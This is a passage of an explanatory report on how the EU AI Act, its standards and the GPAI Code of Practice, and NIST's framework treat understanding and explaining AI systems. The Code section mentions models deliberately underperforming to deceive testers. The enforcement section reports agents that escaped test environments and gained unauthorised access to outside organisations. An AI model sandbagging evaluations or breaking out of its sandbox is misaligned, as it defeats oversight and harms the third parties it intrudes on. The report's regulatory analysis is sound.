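The European Union also eased the duty in Article 17 to run a quality management system, the procedures a provider uses to make sure its products comply. All SMEs without partner or linked enterprises can now meet parts of this duty in a simplified way, which only microenterprises could do before. Small mid-caps can't, but every provider may scale its system to its size as long as it keeps the rigour and protection that compliance requires.

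The file must also contain a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The Commission can no longer impose a standard template for that plan, but it must publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems.

### How a harmonised standard makes a phrase checkable

The Act sets out the results that high-risk systems must achieve, and harmonised standards provide technical solutions for achieving them. The Commission requests these standards from two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and the national bodies comment and vote on them. The Commission then checks the finished standard against its request and, if satisfied, publishes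 the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

Once a standard is published, the authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Providers may instead meet the requirements in another way. The draft quality standard gives the example of a company that makes AI fall detectors and relies on its own technical solution, developed after a detailed risk assessment. The company must then describe that solution in detail under item 7 of Annex IV and persuade the authorities that it is good enough.

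The European Commission's current request is the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), C(2025) 3871. It covers ten subjects, including transparency, human oversight, accuracy and logging. Where applicable, the standards must contain "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods to assess compliance". Each standard must also include an Annex Z that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and identifies any relevant requirement the standard leaves out.

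Article 14, for example, requires that overseers be able to "correctly interpret" an output. Two inspectors could disagree about whether the credit network meets this requirement. A standard could require the developer to show thirty past cases to twenty loan officers, ask each officer what the score means and whether the case needs a second look, and compare the answers with a key written in advance. If the standard also set a pass rate, the inspectors would have a result to check. This test is hypothetical, but a committee writing one like it would have to decide the number of officers, the choice of cases, the correct answers and the pass rate.

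Such a criterion would make operational understanding measurable without requiring anyone to know how the network works. The Commission also defines accuracy in terms of behaviour, as a system's capability to perform the task its developers built it for. Providers must choose suitable metrics, declare them and measure them reliably.

### Why no standard covers technical documentation alone

Technical documentation is not one of the ten subjects. The European Commission instead instructed CEN and CENELEC to make sure that the standards on those subjects fully cover Article 11, "particularly on the quality management system". This makes administrative sense, because a company with good procedures is more likely to keep complete files. But procedures can ensure that somebody writes, reviews and signs the paragraph on parameters without specifying what a good one would contain.

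That coverage could be thin. In the October 2025 draft of the quality standard, the clause on "product documentation" takes up less than a page, according to the contents list. A separate clause on documented information runs to about two pages and concerns the company's records in general. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary by Adam Leon Smith, says the draft must address how a company's processes generate and maintain the Annex IV file and control its quality. The published version may differ in detail.

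Some of the draft's definitions are also less demanding than they sound. "Traceability" means being able to trace an AI system's history, such as its specification, development and testing. It doesn't mean tracing one applicant's score back through the network. "Quality" means meeting the regulatory requirements, whereas in ISO 9001 it also covers what customers expect. Smith remarks that this surprises people new to regulatory quality systems.

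### What "state of the art" means for new interpretability methods

Standards under the request must take account of the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. The European Commission defines this as a developed stage of technical capability that rests on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and is "accepted as good practice in technology". It adds that the state of the art does not necessarily include the latest research if it is still experimental or technologically immature.

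Suppose a university laboratory finds a way to locate the units in a credit network that estimate ethnic origin, and the method works on three networks. However good the science, the committee would have no duty to require the method, because three successes are hardly consolidated findings and no bank yet treats the method as good practice. The case for including it would be much stronger if other laboratories repeated the result on many networks and auditors began to use the method routinely.

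Under the definition, a method must be both supported by evidence and accepted in practice. A popular explanation tool may fail the first condition because the evidence for it is weak, while a well-tested method may fail the second because it is too expensive for most companies to have tried. The Commission does not specify how many replications are enough or whose acceptance counts. The second condition also risks being circular, because companies have less reason to adopt a method that no standard requires, and their not adopting it gives standards committees less reason to require it.

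Still, the words "not necessarily" in the definition allow the committee to include recent work. A provider can also put experimental results in its file as extra evidence, but it can't count on an authority giving them much weight. The state of the art also changes, so a method that is experimental in 2026 could become an ordinary expectation when the committee revises a standard.

The state of the art now also affects what a provider can obtain from its suppliers. If the credit company builds its system on another firm's model, the amended Article 25 requires the two firms to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give, "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art". The credit company can reasonably ask for test results and known failure modes. It would be harder to argue that the supplier must map the model's internal computation if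 techniques for doing so are still experimental.

### Which standards exist so far

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended deadline of 31 August 2025, which the Commission had set ten weeks earlier. According to the European Parliament, one harmonised standard for the AI Act had appeared by 21 October 2026 and the others were still in development. "EN" marks a finished European standard and "prEN" a draft.

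| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft of May 2026, open for national comments |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft issued in August 2026 |

The committee has renumbered the parts of prEN 18229, so a citation of "prEN 18229-1" in an older document may refer to a draft with a different scope. The title and date identify a draft more reliably than the number.

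CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the quality management standard in July. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records that the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision 2026/2274. Smith expected it to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, and CEN-CENELEC also highlights that article. A provider that follows EN 18286 has therefore done much to show that it has suitable procedures. It must still show separately that its system is accurate, that deployers can interpret the output and that people can oversee the system.

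The national members of CEN and CENELEC sell the standards, and most of what the public knows about the drafts comes from contents lists, free previews and specialists' accounts. Readers can learn from these what a draft covers, but little about how strict it is.

The draft European logging standard, previewed in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on recording events that help people analyse hazardous situations, detect substantial modifications and monitor a system in use. None of its headings mentions a model's internal activations. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the draft builds on an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. The draft ties that standard's technical specification to the Act.

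The human oversight draft comes closest to addressing understanding. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, includes clause 5.6, "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools", which covers support for the people who interpret outputs, and the material used to train them. The clause begins on page 21 and the next starts on page 22, so it can't contain much detail. Another short clause covers testing for automation bias. Such tests could usefully check whether explanations do harm, for example by leading loan officers to accept wrong scores more often.

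The headings fit either view of Article 13. "Support" could mean a chart of the facts that lowered a score, or a page in the manual explaining what a score of 54 means. The final text is not yet available, and a developer cannot tell from the contents list whether it must build an explanation tool.

The standards may be delayed further. The Commission's request for them expires on 28 February 2027, and if most of the drafts are unfinished by then, the Commission may have to extend or replace the request, as it did in 2025.

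### Should private standards bodies settle questions about rights?

If the accuracy standard allowed a credit system to refuse creditworthy self-employed people up to twice as often as creditworthy employees, that technical-looking limit would determine how much unequal treatment the law allows. Critics object that private organisations should not make such choices for everyone, especially in meetings that most affected people cannot attend and in documents they have to buy.

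The procedure partly supports this complaint. For the quality management draft, Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations, including trade unions, consumer representatives and the network of equality bodies. They could comment, but national standards bodies cast the votes. In a comment on Smith's article, a reader who took no part in CEN's work asked where the public could read the draft. The draft's annex on consulting people about fundamental rights is only "informative", meaning it offers guidance but imposes no requirement.

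The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, also intervened in November 2026, asking the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Defenders of the standards system can point out that no standard overrides the Act. Under the European Commission's request, a standard may not contradict the Act's definitions or purpose. CEN and CENELEC must bring in experts on fundamental rights and data protection, and must report on how they involved small companies and civil society. The Commission decides whether to give a standard legal effect. The Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards. Without standards, providers would also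 be the first to interpret the Act's open-ended phrases, and they have an interest in reading them narrowly.

This is a good answer to the claim that committees can rewrite the law, but a weaker one to concerns about their practical influence. A provider may depart from a harmonised standard but must then justify its own solution, so most will probably follow the committee's choices. The Court's ruling also concerns finished harmonised standards, which people can obtain only after the committee has made its decisions.

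Precision conflicts with democratic control in harmonised standards. According to Smith, such a standard must not let providers choose freely from a list of controls, as they can under ISO/IEC 42001. This stops a company from picking the easiest measures, but it also gives the choice to the committee that writes the standard. EN 18286 largely avoids the conflict because it deals mainly with procedures. The conflict is harder to avoid in the standards on accuracy, transparency and human oversight, because someone has to set the pass mark for a test of whether a loan officer understands a score.

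## What must developers of general-purpose models know about them?

Many high-risk systems will run on a model that another company trained. Software that ranks job applicants, for instance, may send each CV to a large language model and turn the reply into a score. The AI Act therefore gives the developers of such models duties too. They must know how they built the model, what data and computing power they used, and how it performs in tests. Developers of the most capable models must also look for severe risks, such as help with making weapons. The Act doesn't require any of them to know how the model's internal computation produces its outputs. A voluntary code does give evaluators access to that computation where "appropriate".

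### Why these models have separate rules

A single model can be the basis of hundreds of products, and the companies that make those products know little about it unless its developer tells them. The European Commission's *Recital 101* page gives this as the reason for the rules. "Downstream" providers, which build on someone else's model, need "a good understanding of the models and their capabilities" to integrate the model and meet their own legal duties. Article 53 is narrower. Under the text on the Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer must give these providers information that enables a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", which is operational understanding.

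Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, while 20 trillion tokens would put it over. The Commission can also designate other models, using criteria such as tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page.

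The experts who drafted the code's safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the stricter duties. In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

### What developers must write down, and who receives it

Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to downstream companies, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, and *Annex XII* lists the minimum information for downstream companies.

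| Information | Authorities, on request | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, with maximum size |
| Training data | Type, origin, curation, amount, selection, checks for bias | Type, origin, curation |
| Design choices, with reasons and assumptions | Yes | Not listed |
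| What the developer designed the model to optimise for | Yes | Not listed |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | Not listed |
| Evaluation results | Yes | Not listed |

A developer can supply all of this from its design records and test results. The authorities' file also includes the relevance of the "different parameters", a vague item that also appears in Annex IV, but here it is required only "as applicable". The whole list applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

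*Annex XI* also requires developers of models with systemic risk to describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including criteria, metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, they must describe their adversarial testing and explain how "software components build or feed into each other". This last requirement concerns the system's architecture, not the inside of the network. For example, a developer might explain how a safety filter, a search tool and the model pass text to one another.

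Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming, to find and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The article doesn't specify whether an evaluation should examine only the model's behaviour or its internals as well.

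### The evaluation methods in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, supplies much of this detail. According to the European Commission, its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers, and the transparency chapter includes a form for the documentation. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the Commission, led its drafting. Developers who sign this chapter must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

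The chapter names these evaluation methods:

- sets of questions and answers;
- task-based evaluations;
- benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models;
- red-teaming and other adversarial testing;
- human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model;
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give an unwanted trait in order to study it;
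- simulations;
- proxy evaluations, which replace classified material with a harmless substitute.

These are examples, and a signatory may use others, but it must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Its evaluations must be accurate, reproducible and informative about behaviour outside the test. Independent external evaluators must normally assess the model too. Evaluation teams need enough time, and the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

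Signatories must also try to find the most a model can do. If a model solves 40% of hacking tasks with a plain prompt and 70% with better tools, a tester who reports only the lower figure understates the risk. Signatories must use testing methods that minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report explaining in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, and must name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Naming those conditions requires some predictive understanding, since the developer has to make a claim about situations it hasn't tested. The report must also include the results of all relevant evaluations and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each one, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself.

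After a serious incident, the developer must produce a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs. This is a form of case understanding, but the developer may be able to supply it from logs. For example, the developer could report that an agent had an open internet connection, that its instructions rewarded any working solution and that a safety filter failed. The chapter doesn't explicitly require the developer to trace the cause into the model's weights.

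### Does the Code require anyone to look inside a model?

The safety chapter mentions activations once, in a passage on what evaluation teams need, and never uses the words "interpretability" or "white-box". It refers more often to a model's chain of thought, the text the model writes while working towards an answer. Developers often hide this text from users, but it is still model output, so reading it gives behavioural evidence.

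| What the chapter covers | Status |
|---|---|
| Evaluation teams' access to activations, gradients, raw outputs and chains of thought | Required "as appropriate" |
| Outside evaluators' access to chains of thought after release | Required if available, except for models similar to or safer than one already assessed |
| Developer's monitoring of hidden chains of thought | Example |
| Readable reasoning that represents the model's "inner workings", as a sign of a sound evaluation | Example |
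| Techniques for making chains of thought more transparent | Example |
| Telling the AI Office that chains of thought have become harder to read | Example |
| "Lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" | Possible source of risk to consider |

Gradients, in the first row, are numbers that show how a small change to a weight or an input would change the output. Samwald and colleagues define "including", which introduces the list, as marking a minimum, and "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A signatory must therefore give an evaluation team access to gradients and activations if the team needs them for its evaluation, subject to security measures. The same rule covers independent external evaluators who assess a model before release.

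But the chapter requires access only for evaluations that need it, and it doesn't require anyone to choose such an evaluation. A team that uses only benchmarks and red-teaming doesn't need activations. None of the eight named methods requires examining a model's internals, although researchers studying a model organism could do so.

The chapter's definition of "state of the art" could change this. Harmonised standards for high-risk systems need to reflect only the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, but the Code defines the term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which goes beyond best practice. Signatories must carry out evaluations that are at least state of the art. If researchers showed that reading activations was the most reliable way to catch a model underperforming on purpose, a signatory that ignored the technique would have trouble defending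 its evaluations, even if few companies had adopted it.

### What signing the Code proves

Until a harmonised standard exists, developers may rely on the Code to show that they meet Articles 53 and 55. Those that follow neither the Code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. A signatory can offer its adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance, but the Code states that this is not "conclusive evidence". The AI Office could therefore find that a developer that had carried out every measure in the Code had still broken the law. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies for any standard on general-purpose models, so the Code will probably remain the main way for developers to show compliance for some time.

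The Commission has also published guidelines on these duties. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will base its enforcement on them.

The safety chapter's drafters recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with guidance from the AI Office between reviews. Without updates, the list of examples will quickly become outdated, although signatories must still keep up with the state of the art.

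### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

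The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In September a spokesman for the Commission said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

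The first hard case concerns AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Euronews article, says the AI Office requested more information because it considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen said the subjects included security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing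 the replies and could open formal probes that month.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which could exempt a model still being tested. But *Article 55* explicitly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's "development". Signatories of the Code have also committed to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but a voluntary code cannot bring a model under the Act if the law excludes it.

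### Can a hiring company rely on the developer's information?

Suppose a small company sells a tool that scores job applicants. The tool sends each CV and job description over the internet to another firm's language model, which returns the score. Because the company sells the tool under its own name for a use listed in Annex III, it is the provider of a high-risk system. From 2 December 2027 it must write instructions for employers under Article 13 and keep the technical documentation described in Annex IV. The minimum information it receives from the model's developer will not be enough for either task.

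Annex XII entitles the company to know, for example, that the model has 400 billion parameters, accepts up to 200,000 tokens at once and was trained on web pages, books and computer code. An employer could not use any of this to interpret an applicant's score of 71. Annex XII's list does not include error rates, test results or reasons for design choices.

| What the hiring company must provide | What Annex XII gives it | What it still has to do |
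|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The model's intended tasks and acceptable uses | Define the hiring use and check that the developer allows it |
| General logic | Architecture and number of parameters | Describe its own instructions to the model and how it calculates the score |
| Design choices and reasons | Nothing on the model's design | Explain its own choices and ask the developer about the model |
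| Training data | Type, origin and curation | Ask for more detail if this is too general |
| Accuracy, including for particular groups | Nothing | Test the finished tool |
| Help with interpreting outputs | Nothing | Explain what the scores mean and where they mislead |

The company can argue that the law entitles it to more information. Annex XII sets only a minimum, and Article 53 also requires the developer's information to "enable" downstream providers to comply with their own obligations. If the developer knows that its model rates CVs with career gaps unfairly, the company can hardly write honest instructions without knowing this too. But the developer can still protect its trade secrets, and it may never have tested the model for hiring. Discrimination in recruitment is not one of the four risks that the Code's signatories must always assess.

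The company can gather much of the missing evidence itself. It could take 2,000 real CVs, make two copies of each that differ only in the applicant's name, and score both. If the scores differ by more than five points in 240 pairs, and the copy with the German name does better in 190 of those, the company has found a problem it must address and document. This test requires only ordinary access to the model. The result belongs in the test reports that Annex IV requires, and the company can also use it to decide what to warn employers about.

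Testing cannot reveal why the developer chose its training data or what it designed the model to optimise for. The company's file may be acceptable without a full account of either, because Annex IV, in the European Commission's text, requires information "as applicable to the relevant AI system". National authorities can also request the developer's *Annex XI* file, which contains both, so an authority may learn things about the hiring tool that the company doesn't know.

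The developer may also replace the model behind the same internet address, leaving the company with test results for a model it no longer uses. Article 53 requires the developer to keep its information up to date, but Annex XII doesn't list changes in behaviour. The company should therefore use the written agreement that Article 25 requires between it and its supplier to secure notice of changes, a fixed version of the model and any relevant test results. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a channel through which downstream providers like the company can complain to the AI Office if the developer does not meet its duties.

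The company could instead download an open-source model. It would then control when the model changed and would have white-box access, so it could look for mechanistic evidence that the model was using applicants' ethnic origin. But it might know less about how the developer had built and tested the model. The developer doesn't have to supply the Annex XII information or keep the Annex XI file if the model poses no systemic risk and the developer has published the weights and information about the architecture and usage. It must still publish a summary of the training content.

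## What does NIST mean by "explainable and interpretable"?

The AI Act relies on the word "interpret" without defining it, whereas NIST defines both explainability and interpretability in section 3.5 of the AI Risk Management Framework. It describes explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of the system's purpose. Read literally, the first definition means that explainability requires mechanistic understanding, which is the closest any of the three frameworks comes to requiring it. But NIST's advice on applying the framework allows an organisation to get by with much less understanding than that.

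### What, how and why

NIST pairs each term with a question that the organisation should be able to answer. Here is how those questions apply to the applicant whom the bank refused with a score of 54.

| Term | Question | What it covers | What the bank could provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "What happened" | How much information people have about a system they interact with | A statement that a neural network scored her, with details of its training data and intended use |
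| Explainability | "How" the system made the decision | The mechanisms behind its operation | An account of how the network turns forty facts into one score |
| Interpretability | "Why" it made the decision | What the output means in context | What a score of 54 means and why she got it |

The last row covers both possible meanings of "interpret" in Article 13 of the AI Act, because NIST also suggests telling people why a system made a particular prediction, which is case understanding.

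These terms are easy to confuse. Researchers who study a network's internal units call their field mechanistic interpretability, but in NIST's vocabulary they are working on explainability. NIST's own usage also varies: its 2021 report on explainable AI calls decision trees and other models that a person can read directly "self-interpretable", while its later guidance calls them "inherently explainable". A buyer who wants an "interpretable" model should therefore define the word in the contract.

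### Does the definition require mechanisms?

An engineer would satisfy the literal definition of explainability by showing which groups of units combine income with debt and how the score depends on them. But a "representation" could also be something cruder, such as a flow chart or a simpler model that imitates the network. NIST doesn't specify how detailed the representation must be.

NIST also treats a lack of explainability as a risk, which an organisation may manage "by describing how AI systems function". The description should suit the reader's role, knowledge and skill. The bank might give its loan officers operational understanding by telling them that the network compares applicants with past borrowers and makes more mistakes about self-employed applicants.

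NIST says this advice assumes that people perceive risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output or put it in context. If so, a good description is a reasonable remedy. But if the network estimates ethnic origin from postcode and occupation without the bank knowing, a description will not help much because it will omit that mechanism.

The framework also gives organisations a lot of freedom. NIST (2023) explains that the framework's actions are not a checklist and that users may select among its categories and subcategories. The bank could therefore leave out the subcategory on explanation and still use the rest. NIST accepts that an organisation may face a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and asks it to justify its choice openly.

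### What the Playbook suggests under MEASURE 2.9

The outcome in subcategory MEASURE 2.9 is that "the AI model is explained, validated, and documented" and that people interpret its output in context. The subcategory doesn't specify who should explain the model, to whom, or in how much detail.

The Playbook, a voluntary online companion to the framework, gives some more detail. Its chapter on assessing risks, *Measure*, lists eleven suggested actions for MEASURE 2.9. One is to use inherently explainable models, such as decision trees, linear models or sets of rules, "when possible or available". Another is to explain systems using several methods, including charts, measures of each input's importance, and model extraction, which trains a simpler model to imitate the original.

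NIST warns that such explanations may not summarise a complex system accurately. It therefore suggests testing them for fidelity (how well they match the model), consistency and resistance to manipulation. It also suggests asking users and affected people, before deployment, whether the explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. NIST's other suggestions are to record the type of model, its training data and its decision thresholds, report error rates for different demographic groups, and check whether the model changes over time.

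The bank could do nearly all of this without examining the model's weights or activations. Behavioural evidence is therefore largely enough to follow the Playbook here, even though NIST defines explainability in terms of mechanisms.

It also lets the organisation set its own standard. It suggests documenting what level of explainability or interpretability the system's purpose requires and, in a neighbouring subcategory, how the organisation will ensure "a level of explainability or interpretability" if a third party created the AI. The hiring company that rents a language model would have to work out the second of these itself, because NIST does not supply an answer.

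Researchers disagree about how often a readable model is "possible". *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) reports that some researchers expect such models to be less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disagrees, and recommends avoiding opaque models for high-stakes decisions unless someone can prove that no readable model is equally accurate. Suppose the bank's scorecard predicts repayment correctly for 88% of borrowers and its network for 90%. Under Rudin's rule, the bank would have to show that no scorecard could reach 90%. The Playbook cites Rudin's paper, but the bank could follow the Playbook's advice by recording both figures and explaining why it chose the network.

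### MEASURE 1.1: recording what the organisation cannot measure

Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations choose ways to measure their risks, starting with the most significant. They must also document any risks or trustworthiness characteristics that "will not – or cannot – be measured". Explainability is one of NIST's trustworthiness characteristics, so an organisation may record that it has no way to measure it. NIST suggests including a justification and any metrics the organisation considered and rejected.

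The bank might write that it uses a feature attribution tool to explain refusals but knows no reliable way to check the tool's reasons against the network's computation, and that a loan officer therefore reviews every disputed case. This record would help an auditor see which of the bank's claims lacked evidence. But the words "will not" also cover a company that could run a test but decides not to. NIST sets no standard for an adequate justification, so a company might write only that testing was too expensive.

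MEASURE 1.1 excuses an organisation from measuring something, but not from explaining it. Under MEASURE 2.9, a bank that cannot explain its network can switch to a readable model, explain the network from outside and test the explanations, or describe in general terms how it works. If it can do none of these well, it should record the gap and consider whether to use the network at all. NIST asks organisations to decide whether AI is appropriate for a given purpose before they deploy it. A provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act has less freedom, since it cannot avoid Article 13 by documenting that deployers cannot interpret the output.

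### The four principles of explainable AI

NIST's longest discussion of explanation is in NISTIR 8312, a 2021 report by Phillips and colleagues that section 3.5 of the framework recommends. They accept that some AI systems may not need explanations, and propose four principles for those that do.

| Principle | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both | The bank gives the applicant a reason, right or wrong |
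| Meaningful | The intended audience understands the explanation | She understands that missed payments count against her |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, the system's process or both | Missed payments really did lower her score |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in conditions it was designed for, and when confident enough | The network declines to score someone with no financial history |

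The first two principles do not require an explanation to be true, so Dun & Bradstreet's misleading "equal weighting" explanation could have met both. The principle of explanation accuracy rules out such explanations. It differs from decision accuracy, because a network can correctly predict that someone will default while the bank gives the wrong reason for the prediction.

Making an explanation more accurate can make it less meaningful to its audience. A complete account of the computation would be useless to most applicants, but a sentence they can follow leaves most of it out. Phillips and colleagues therefore allow different measures of accuracy for different audiences.

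They also define a system's "process" to include its design, its documentation and information about its data. Since an explanation may reflect the reason for the output "and/or" the process, an accurate account of how the developers built the network could satisfy the third principle, even if nobody knew why the applicant scored 54. The August 2020 draft was stricter. According to Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (2020), it called for evidence or reasons for all of a system's outputs, and for explanations that reflected how the system generated them.

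The report illustrates knowledge limits with software that identifies birds. The software should decline to answer if a user submits a picture of an apple, which it was not designed to identify, or a photograph too blurred to show which bird it is. The credit network could meet this principle without anyone understanding its units if it reliably detected unfamiliar applicants. Phillips and colleagues found little research on how to evaluate this ability.

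NIST's "Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" also compares AI systems with people, whose explanations of their own decisions it describes as "largely unreliable". A loan officer who refuses an applicant may sincerely give a reason that played no part in her decision. This is a fair objection to demanding perfect explanations only from machines, but the applicant still needs to know whether the bank's reason is true.

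### Did NIST explain how to measure explanation accuracy?

In *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper*, Burt and Hall (2020) wrote on behalf of bnh.ai, a firm that advises companies on the legal and technical risks of AI. They said the draft's accuracy principle came "tantalizingly close" to useful guidance but gave no concrete information on how to assess an explanation. They also said major lenders feared spending years and millions of dollars on a technique, only to find that it was inaccurate or that regulators rejected it.

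They proposed several checks. A lender could create artificial data in which the causes of the outcomes are known, then see whether the technique finds them. It could also test whether the explanations stay stable when the developer slightly changes the model, or compare them with those from an older, readable model. They added that NIST should say so if it thought studies with human participants were the best test. In *Comment Template for First Public Draft*, Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020) also thought the draft had missed some of what makes an explanation good, including its accuracy.

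The final report reviews published ways of testing an explanation's accuracy, such as deleting the parts of an image that the explanation marks as important and measuring how much the model's score changes. But Phillips and colleagues do not recommend one method or set a pass mark, and they write that researchers are still developing metrics. The Playbook later advised organisations to test fidelity but did not choose a measure either.

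The lenders' problem therefore remains. In NIST's defence, if it had chosen a measure before researchers agreed on one, it could have endorsed a bad test. NIST also could not have promised that regulators would accept the results, because it does not regulate lenders.

### What the generative AI profile adds

NIST released the Generative AI Profile, known as AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024. It applies the existing framework to the particular risks of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. For MEASURE 2.9, the profile names explanation techniques suited to these models:

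- counterfactual prompts, which change one detail of a request to see whether the answer changes;
- occlusion, which removes words from the request;
- surrogate models, which imitate the original in a simpler form;
- gradient-based attributions, which use the model's gradients to estimate how much each part of the input affected the output;
- analysis of embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words or passages.

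The hiring company used counterfactual prompts when it scored pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. With ordinary access to the rented model, it could also try occlusion and build a surrogate. Gradients normally require white-box access, so NIST comes nearer to mechanistic evidence with these, but a gradient shows how sensitive an output is to an input, not what the units in between compute. The profile also suggests documenting the model's architecture, training and fine-tuning, which are facts about its design.

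### What the revision may change

NIST plans to update the Playbook after it revises the framework. It does not appear to have published a draft of the revised framework, so the 2023 definitions and both subcategories still apply. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which will point operators to specific practices.

If NIST broadly interprets the White House's 2025 instruction on diversity, equity and inclusion, it could change or remove a suggested action under MEASURE 2.9, reporting error rates across demographic groups. Its removal would matter to the bank's applicants, because comparing groups is one of the simplest ways to detect an unfair model that nobody can explain. NIST may also make changes of its own, and nobody outside NIST can tell whether it will keep the reference to mechanisms until it publishes a draft.

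### Where the framework has practical force

The Texas safe harbour can save companies that follow NIST's advice from a large fine. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* lists penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company can cure and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it cannot. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The attorney general must first give the company 60 days to cure the violation, according to Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025).

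Law firms describe the NIST defence differently. Greenberg Traurig says a company is not liable if it substantially complies with the framework or a similar standard. Skadden says the defence is for companies that "discover violations", and lists compliance with the Generative AI Profile as one way to discover them. Under Skadden's narrower reading, a company that learned of its violation only from the attorney general might get no protection, however closely it had followed NIST.

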